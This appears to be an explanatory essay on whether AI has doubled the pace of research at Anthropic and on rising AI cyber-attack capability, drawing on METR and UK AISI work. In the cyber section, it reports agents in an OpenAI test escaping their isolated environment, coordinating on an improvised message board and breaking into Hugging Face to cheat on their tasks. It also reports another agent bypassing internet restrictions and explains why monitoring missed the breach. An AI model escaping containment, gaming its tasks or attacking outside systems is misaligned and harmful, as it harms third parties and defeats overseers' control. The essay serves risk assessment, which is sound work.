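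Another way to measure the speed-up is to ask staff to estimate it. A forum post by wunan cites an Anthropic system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) in which heavy users of AI put their own speed-up at a median of 2 times and a mean of more than 3. By October 2026, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They had given about half that figure a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

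According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that people answered with little effort. A gain for one person also doesn't fully carry over to the company. Suppose AI makes someone 12 times faster at half of their job and no faster at the other half. Work that used to take 10 hours now takes 5 hours plus 25 minutes, so the person is only 1.8 times faster overall. If the slow half consists of waiting for experiments to finish, an even better model will hardly help.

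People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed AI users on how much AI changed the value of their work. Looking back, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025. They estimated a factor of 2 for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 for March 2027. METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

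The answers also fit poorly with the forecasts of accelerating uplift. As the value rose from 1.3 to 2, the part that comes from AI rose from 0.3 to 1, doubling about every 7 months. The respondents expected the value to rise from 2 to 2.5 over a year, which would raise AI's part only from 1 to 1.5. They therefore expected the growth in AI's help to slow, while Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that the equivalent quantity keeps doubling every 5 months.

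Records of engineers' code output avoid the problem of self-assessment. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calculated that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code without regard to quality.

Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original paper on time horizons, tried to work out what eight times the code implies for research. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone make an Anthropic researcher more than twice as productive, under every standard economic model he tried. A simple model of this type is

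research output = codeᵃ × other workᵃ′, with a + a′ = 1

where a is the importance of coding. If coding and other work matter equally, a is ½, and eight times the code with the same amount of other work gives 8^½, or 2.8 times the output. The assumption to worry about is that a line of code written today is worth as much as a line written in 2024. If AI writes so much padding that a line is worth only a quarter as much, the eightfold increase is really twofold, and output rises 1.4 times. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and only Claude has checked his mathematics.

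### Anthropic's two indices

Anthropic described an index of research automation in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. According to that index, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. The increase is large, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

The share of work that Claude leads is also different from the speed-up in research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest of the work went no faster, research would speed up by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. Most of the benefit may come from the other 74%, where people lead and Claude assists, but the index doesn't measure that benefit.

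A forecast of such a share can't be much more precise than a range, because there are only two well-separated values and the shape of the curve is unknown. A straight line through the February and August figures reaches 50% in February 2027. But shares often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the odds grow by a constant factor, and that curve reaches 50% as early as October 2026. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post on METR's investigation, extrapolates the same data and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and come close to full automation by the end of that year.

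Anthropic's second index, AECI, is its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. AECI measures the pace of progress directly, so it is more relevant to the threshold than surveys or code are.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic fitted a straight line through the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the line. If AI had already been speeding up all of Anthropic's research, one would expect Opus 4.7 to have benefited too. But Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and wasn't an attempt to advance the frontier, so neither model's score settled whether AI was speeding up the research.

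### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic first had to judge this evidence on 10 February 2026, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, its policy's threshold for automating research at the time. It added that the threshold was difficult to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy. The new version requires regular risk reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all its released models.

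In the first of these reports, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It relied on a survey of 16 employees because its autonomy tests were saturated.

METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Sixteen people are too few to learn much from. Even if all 16 had said that the model couldn't do a researcher's job, as many as 17% of a larger group might have disagreed, because a random sample of 16 from such a group would still be unanimous about 5% of the time (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). METR also objected to the wording of the questions and the coarse answer options, and it discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

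METR objected that Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research but had ignored the possibility that AI would greatly speed it up before then. This matters more for timing than the flaws in the survey, because a developer that waits for full automation may miss the period in which all its other forecasts go wrong.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the conclusion did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which was already more capable than Opus 4.6.

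### The August report in two versions

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that this one-month lag would have mattered less at the pace of progress a year earlier. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, says Anthropic seemed less confident in that estimate than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

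In the public version of its report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two differ. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

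Both versions could be accurate, because 1.97 is less than 2. But a reader told "not yet by a factor of 2" might easily assume 1.3 or 1.5 and see no reason to hurry. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

In its full *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's threshold, which is meant as an early warning. If so, the warning should have gone out four months before anyone outside the company learned of it.

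Between the report and the review, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, dated 1 September, states that Mythos 5.1 remained well below the ability of the company's human researchers and that its effect on the pace of research was "in line with current trends". That is reassuring only if the current trend is safe, because a model that is on trend can still push a company over a threshold that depends on how steep the trend has become.

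### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of what Anthropic spent running AI agents.

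METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was about 13.6 points a year, the new rate is about 26, slightly below the 27 needed to make two years' progress in one.

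Three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, contributed to that result. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR reached 1.9 by adding the newer models. Outsiders were slow to see the acceleration because they couldn't test those models.

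Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, a range wider than the confidence interval. A value of 1.1 would mean that almost nothing has changed, while 2.9 would put Anthropic well past its threshold. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.

METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but stressed that this figure is very uncertain. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

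METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material, which they did. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

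Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and he agreed with many of its conclusions. His reason is serious, because publishing methods for faster research would help every company reach every capability threshold sooner. But it also means the public will see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

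Mowshowitz infers that the public version contains only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to make, and that the full case is stronger. The report gives some support to a more cautious reading, because METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. Most METR staff on the project ended up believing in a factor of around two, but some disagreed. Outsiders must take their judgment largely on trust unless Congress subpoenas Anthropic, a step that the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and Mowshowitz endorses.

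### Anthropic and OpenAI make their determinations

While METR was finishing its work, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* records an amendment on 2 November, and Anthropic amended the filing again on 10 November.

In an amended version, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its threshold for accelerated research. UA.News reports that the warning concerned future models, and that the company had not identified any current model as having crossed the threshold but was still evaluating the data. Anthropic also admitted that it had not always noticed promptly when its development sped up, and that this might happen again. Such delays matter because a developer that plans by this threshold needs to notice in time that it has been crossed.

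On 10 November, Anthropic determined, based on the models it expected to have, that the threshold was met. It had released Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before and had written in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold.

Both statements can be true because the threshold applies to a rate of progress, while a system card covers one model. No single model doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress. Researchers used a series of models during the year, each somewhat more helpful than the last, and the newest had been in use for only part of it. A company can therefore judge each model to be below the threshold even as its overall pace exceeds it. Anthropic avoids this by basing its determination on a forecast of what the next models will do, which also makes the date of the crossing a matter of judgment.

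Not everyone accepts the distinction. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled his discussion of this part of the system card "We Are Being Gaslit Here". Ajeya Cotra of METR compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's policy and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has commercial reasons both to overstate and to understate how much its models speed up its research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus presents "closing the loop", or using its models to build better models, as the core of its business plan. Investors may welcome evidence that this is working, while customers and regulators may worry about it. An outside evaluator with access to the data helps counter either bias, if it can publish its findings.

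OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, which it defines as giving each of its researchers the equivalent of a good research engineer. In the company's records of its own research tasks, agents finished only about a third of the 4-to-8-hour tasks unaided. This is compatible with the rating, because researchers can run several agents at once and step in when one goes wrong, and a human engineer also needs some supervision. But the rating does not measure how much OpenAI's progress has sped up, so nobody can use it to adjust a forecast.

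### Is AI the cause of the steeper index?

Anthropic's threshold requires that AI be the reason for the acceleration, and a steeper line on a chart can't establish that. METR's estimates allow a rough calculation. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution to a total factor of 1.9 is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

which falls short of two. The next table repeats the calculation for METR's other estimates.

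| Total acceleration | Where the figure comes from | Acceleration due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.3 |
| 1.5 | Lower end of the interval | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | Central estimate | 1.7 |
| 2.8 | Upper end of the interval | 2.4 |

The total would have to reach 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. That value is within METR's interval, so the data do not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by October 2026.

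Even this calculation overstates AI's contribution in one respect. The factor of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, while the 80% applies only to the latest part of that year. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time, so AI's share for the whole year must be below 80%. However, if the pace was still rising in October, the current factor may be higher than the average.

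The calculation also assumes that progress would have continued at its old pace without AI, which may not be true. METR thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because research yields diminishing returns and depends on growing amounts of computing power, so something else must have grown remarkably fast to produce one. If Anthropic's progress would have slowed to 0.8 times its earlier pace without AI, then AI has multiplied it by 1.9 / 0.8, or about 2.4. If other improvements would have raised it to 1.3 times that pace, AI has multiplied it by only about 1.5. The threshold lies between these two results, and nobody can observe which case is closer to the truth.

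The most obvious other explanation for the steeper index is faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR had the internal figures to check this and is confident that it wasn't responsible.

New training methods are harder to rule out as an explanation. Epoch AI found an acceleration in public data and attributed it to reasoning models. Anthropic was already training such models during METR's baseline period, which ran until October 2025, so the switch to them should have steepened the earlier part of the line. But the companies then used much more reinforcement learning, which could have steepened the later part whether or not AI helped with the research.

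METR offers two possible explanations for why its estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, making the baseline pace too low. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was about 36% higher than its scores suggest, the factor of 1.9 falls to 1.4. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, which would distort the comparison with them.

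The other developers are not a clean control group because they use AI in their research too. A factor of 1.4 for the whole industry could mean that AI speeds up everyone's research moderately, or that Anthropic uses it more effectively than the rest. It could also mean that something unrelated to AI assistance sped up the whole industry.

The early part of the acceleration doesn't fit well with AI as the main cause, as METR acknowledges. The index turned upward in October 2025, before most of the increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers merged. That increase began in 2025, when Claude became able to run the code it wrote, and steepened in 2026 as models started to work for longer without help. The index's continued rapid growth in the summer of 2026, when AI did far more of the work, fits better with AI as the main cause.

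A company could measure AI's effect directly by taking AI away from some randomly chosen research teams for a few months and comparing their progress with that of the other teams. The teams without AI would lose time, and they might resist, much as some developers in METR's trial refused to do certain tasks without AI. They would also still benefit from what the other teams discovered with AI. Without an experiment, the best evidence is probably a detailed account of which improvements made the new models better and who or what came up with them. METR saw attributions of progress to individual staff members, but the public can't examine them.

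The speedup may also differ between kinds of progress. METR's warning that AECI may exaggerate improvement because its tasks are easy to check applies here too. But METR also notes that AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effect, so it could instead understate the improvement. Anthropic's research has very likely sped up on well-specified tasks, and AI is the most plausible main cause of the acceleration in 2026. It is much less certain that AI has doubled the pace of progress towards dangerous abilities outside those tasks.

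### Does the feedback loop sustain itself?

AI Futures Project's shortest forecasts assume that the feedback loop between better models and faster research will keep accelerating, which is a stronger claim than that AI has doubled the pace of research once. Each advance makes AI more helpful to researchers, but it also uses up the easiest discoveries, so the next advance takes more work. The loop will keep accelerating only if the first effect outweighs the second.

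A simple formula shows how the race can go. Let s be the factor by which each equal step in capability speeds up research, and h the factor by which the next step becomes harder. If the present step takes 12 months, the step that comes n steps later takes

12 × (h / s)ⁿ months

The table uses invented values, with research speeding up by half at every step in all three cases.

| Speed-up per step (s) | Added difficulty (h) | First step | Second | Third | Fourth |
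|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |

In the top row, the steps shrink so fast that the formula puts infinitely many of them within five years, which means only that some other limit must take over before then. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. Measuring only how much AI speeds up researchers would give the same figure in every row. Telling the rows apart also requires knowing how quickly discoveries become harder to make, which METR's factor of 1.9 doesn't measure.

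The 1.9 is some evidence that discoveries were not getting harder much faster than AI was improving research. If they had been, the index would have been flattening, but it became steeper. Anthropic also had more staff, more computing power and new training methods during that period, so the steepening doesn't show that the loop sustains itself, which would require it to continue accelerating without such outside help.

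METR found no major obstacle or strongly diminishing returns inside Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how hard METR looked or what it might have missed.

Experiments are likely to limit how much AI can speed up AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas on computers, and writing code faster doesn't make those tests finish sooner. If experiments take up half the time needed for an advance, even an infinitely fast AI researcher can only double the pace. If they take up a fifth, the limit is five times. AI could raise the limit by choosing better experiments or making them need less computing power, but that requires the kind of judgment at which models have so far been weakest. Anthropic may be much closer to its limit than the recent acceleration suggests, or still far from it.

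The need for human work also limits how much AI can speed up research. In his summary of METR's conclusions, McCandlish wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. As long as every advance requires some human work, progress can't go faster than people can do that work for long. A model that no longer needed human help could remove this limit suddenly, and past measurements of AI as an assistant would then be a poor guide to the pace of research.

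Anthropic may also choose to keep people involved in AI research. UA.News reports that the company told investors in its prospectus that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to preserve human control. But as Mowshowitz reads the same prospectus, the company also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't automate that work. A forecaster has to guess which concern will have more influence on the company's decision.

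The date a threshold is reached depends heavily on whether a speedup in research holds steady, grows or fades. Suppose a threshold would have been 24 months away at the old pace, and research now runs twice as fast. If that pace holds, the developer will reach the threshold in 12 months. If the pace doubles again after 6 months, it will take 9 months, and if the old pace returns after 6 months, it will take 18. A safeguard that takes a year to build, started now, would be ready just in time in the first case, three months late in the second and six months early in the third. Measurements taken at the start would be the same in all three cases.

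## Cyber attack: test scores compared with real incidents

Cyber attack is the only dangerous capability with forecasts, test results and real break-ins by AI models from the same year. Break-ins leave records, whereas testers can test for biological weapons capability only through proxy tasks, and nobody can observe how fast AI research would have gone without AI. The best-documented AI break-in of 2026 began inside a dangerous-capability evaluation.

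### A time horizon for cyber tasks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release, calculates a time horizon from cybersecurity tasks alone. In each task of its "narrow suite", a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. Experts have timed over a third of the tasks, and AISI estimates the times for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

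In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, close to the doubling time it calculates from METR's software tasks. Leaving out any one model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model accounts for the newer figure.

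The revision could ruin a developer's plan, for example if the developer expects danger at three doublings above the November 2025 level and needs 18 months to build its safeguard.

| Doubling time | Three doublings take | Threshold date | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 months | November 2027 | May 2026 |
| 4.7 months | 14 months | January 2027 | July 2025 |

In November the developer thinks it has six months to spare. Three months later it learns that it should have started work on the safeguard before it made the plan. If it begins at once, the safeguard will be ready in August 2027, seven months late.

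Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, and its test suite was running out of hard tasks. Only six tasks take an expert 8 hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the limit on how much text it could produce.

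That limit is 2.5 million tokens per task (a token is a word or part of a word). AISI keeps the limit fixed so that it can compare old models with new ones, and without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. In larger exercises AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and recent models benefit most from the extra tokens. The horizon measured under the limit therefore understates what models can do, and it probably understates their growth too, because the limit restricts newer models more.

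### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine many, so AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the first range, The Last Ones, in which a model starts with access to the network and must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps in nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it.

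No model had completed the range before April 2026. The second range in the table, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Published | Model | Range | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Cooling Tower | none |
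| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |

AISI also counts the steps that a model completes, which should show how close it is to full success. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives an average of 16 steps for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged only about 18, hardly more than Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview, the next model, sometimes completed every step, though a forecaster who saw Opus 4.6 stop halfway might have assumed that the second half was still a long way off.

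The two versions of Mythos Preview also show that a model can change between releases. With ten attempts each, the rise from three completions to six could be luck, but the later version also completed a range that the earlier one never completed. A developer who tests each model only once, early on, could miss such an improvement.

### OpenAI's path from High to Critical

In OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

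OpenAI first treated a release as High, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

A team that started preparing for Critical at High would have had just under seven months, so a safeguard that takes a year would have been five months late. OpenAI paused some work on Astra without waiting for proof, but other OpenAI models had broken into another company four weeks before the August announcement.

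### The July breach of Hugging Face

The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them.

AI agents taking the test escaped the test environment. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

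An internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, and agents running on Sol also took part. Nobody had told them to attack it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that they were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks by finding the solutions elsewhere.

OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion, and the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters the same day. OpenAI connected the two incidents on 20 July.

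The first known attempt to get out of the isolated environment was on 8 May, when an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet. OpenAI staff then had three chances to notice what was happening.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was | 46 |
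| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to the cyber test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal server | OpenAI took the server offline, added protections and resumed cyber tests on 7 July | 6 |

On 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, agents were on the internet again.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the three warnings as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Outsiders therefore have to rely on OpenAI's account for much of the story, including the three warnings, which all came before that week.

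### Did OpenAI fail to measure the danger, or to act on it?

The public forecasts had been roughly right about ability. In April AISI had concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would bypass current cybersecurity within months, according to CBS News' *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years*. Anyone who took both seriously would have expected that a model could soon break into a real company.

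They would have had less reason to expect the model to attack without being told to. AISI gives the models it tests a target and tells them to attack it. This measures what a model can do for an attacker, which is what a safeguard against misuse depends on, but not how likely a model is to attack somebody else because its own task is too hard.

The tests also measured agents working alone. At Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be separate divided up the work and shared what they found, and OpenAI thinks this let them do much more than any one of them could have done. Testing single agents can therefore understate what many agents can do when running at once, which is how a developer uses its models every day.

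Scores can even fall when agents act more dangerously. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no known solution. Yet they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A scoring program that counts correct answers records a failure on such a task, even if the agent has broken into a real company's systems to look for the answer.

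I don't think these gaps in measurement explain the breach, because OpenAI had seen the agents' actual behaviour weeks earlier and already had a safeguard that might have stopped them. It was using automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs and in most of its staff's work with coding agents, but it had not connected the monitors to these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the version of the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

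ChatGPT's standard software and instructions would also have helped. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models running with them were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure. In the scheduling formula, these protections had a short lead time because OpenAI had already built them. A better estimate of the threshold date would have made little difference, because the team hadn't applied them to its riskiest tests.

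The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had some reason to do so. ExploitGym tests models' ability to hack, so an alert about hacking is less surprising there than it would be elsewhere. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for the response did not recognize the importance of the message board at the time. Since then, it has written clearer rules on who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

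The isolated environment was a different kind of mistake. OpenAI had designed it for the threat it understood at the time, and the agents got through by using flaws nobody had known about. A company that tests whether a model can find unknown flaws needs a test environment that stays safe if the model can find them. That environment must be ready before the test, and OpenAI needed it even earlier, because agents were already getting onto the internet during training in May. This case fits Barnett and Thiergart's warning that a test after training may come too late.

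### The pauses, and the other laboratories

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal model on 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It moved staff to security and alignment, and reports significant costs and delays to its research.

OpenAI had to stop again within a month because the August controls were not enough for its September models. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI stopped the affected run itself, then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools.

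Other organisations had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents with internet access took sustained action against real people during one of AISI's cyber tests. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. It had resumed most testing by 1 October.

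These three organisations were running the tests and probably know more than anyone else about how well AI models can hack. It is unlikely that any of them was caught unprepared because it lacked a benchmark score.

### Zero Energy, and the objection that nobody is defending

The usual objection to cyber ranges is that nobody defends them. AISI itself noted in April that its ranges had no active defenders and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Results from such ranges therefore reveal little about how a model would perform against a defended network.

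AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). It simulates a company that does sensitive research and has automated protection against malicious software on its network. Unlike in The Last Ones, AISI did not plant a route for the model to find (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The results came out on 1 December.

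| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, who had expected the range to remain unbeaten for much longer. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the results by CursDeGuvernare, says that AI cyber ability grew faster in 2026 than AISI forecast, even though AISI kept raising its forecasts all year.

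Testing on Zero Energy gave almost no warning. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in June, never solved it, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it in every completed run. Barnett and Thiergart had worried that a model might gain both the precursor ability and the dangerous one between two rounds of testing, and something close to that happened. AISI also took about as long to build the range as models took to go from first solving The Last Ones occasionally to solving Zero Energy in every completed run.

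Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats about applying the result to real networks. No security team was watching or responding, one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work with the simulation, and the network was small, with none of the cloud services that most companies use. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* adds that a setup error let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI will correct this in the next version and test starting positions both inside and outside the network.

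Other limits of the test could make it understate what the models can do. AISI didn't let a person guide the models, and it thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". The NCSC's Peter Haigh warns against treating the result as proof that AI can defeat any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team. But he also notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

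The July breach of Hugging Face is the best available evidence against the objection, because agents broke into a working company with real security. Those agents ran on Sol and a model of similar scale, yet Sol later failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. If AISI had had the range ready in June, a developer might have concluded from Sol's score that the model could not break into a protected network.

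The two cases differ, though. Sol worked alone on Zero Energy and had no login credentials. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents worked together and found credentials that people had left exposed online, and the other model did most of the damage. Monitoring can make a real network harder to attack than a simulated one, though carelessness by the people who use it can also make it easier.

The evidence on defenders is also mixed. The agents were not stealthy. They set off alerts on 27 June and 5 July and overloaded one of OpenAI's servers until it went down. Stopping the test at the first alert would have prevented the breach, so AISI's critics are right that defenders matter. But OpenAI's security team investigated both alerts, and the agents still got out. Once inside Hugging Face, they spread in less than 13 hours, while OpenAI took eight days to notice.

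We also can't tell from one breach how often such an attack would succeed. OpenAI mentions that the agents made various other attempts that failed, but without a count of those, nobody can calculate a success rate to compare with 12 out of 12.

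## Biological weapons: test scores compared with laboratory trials

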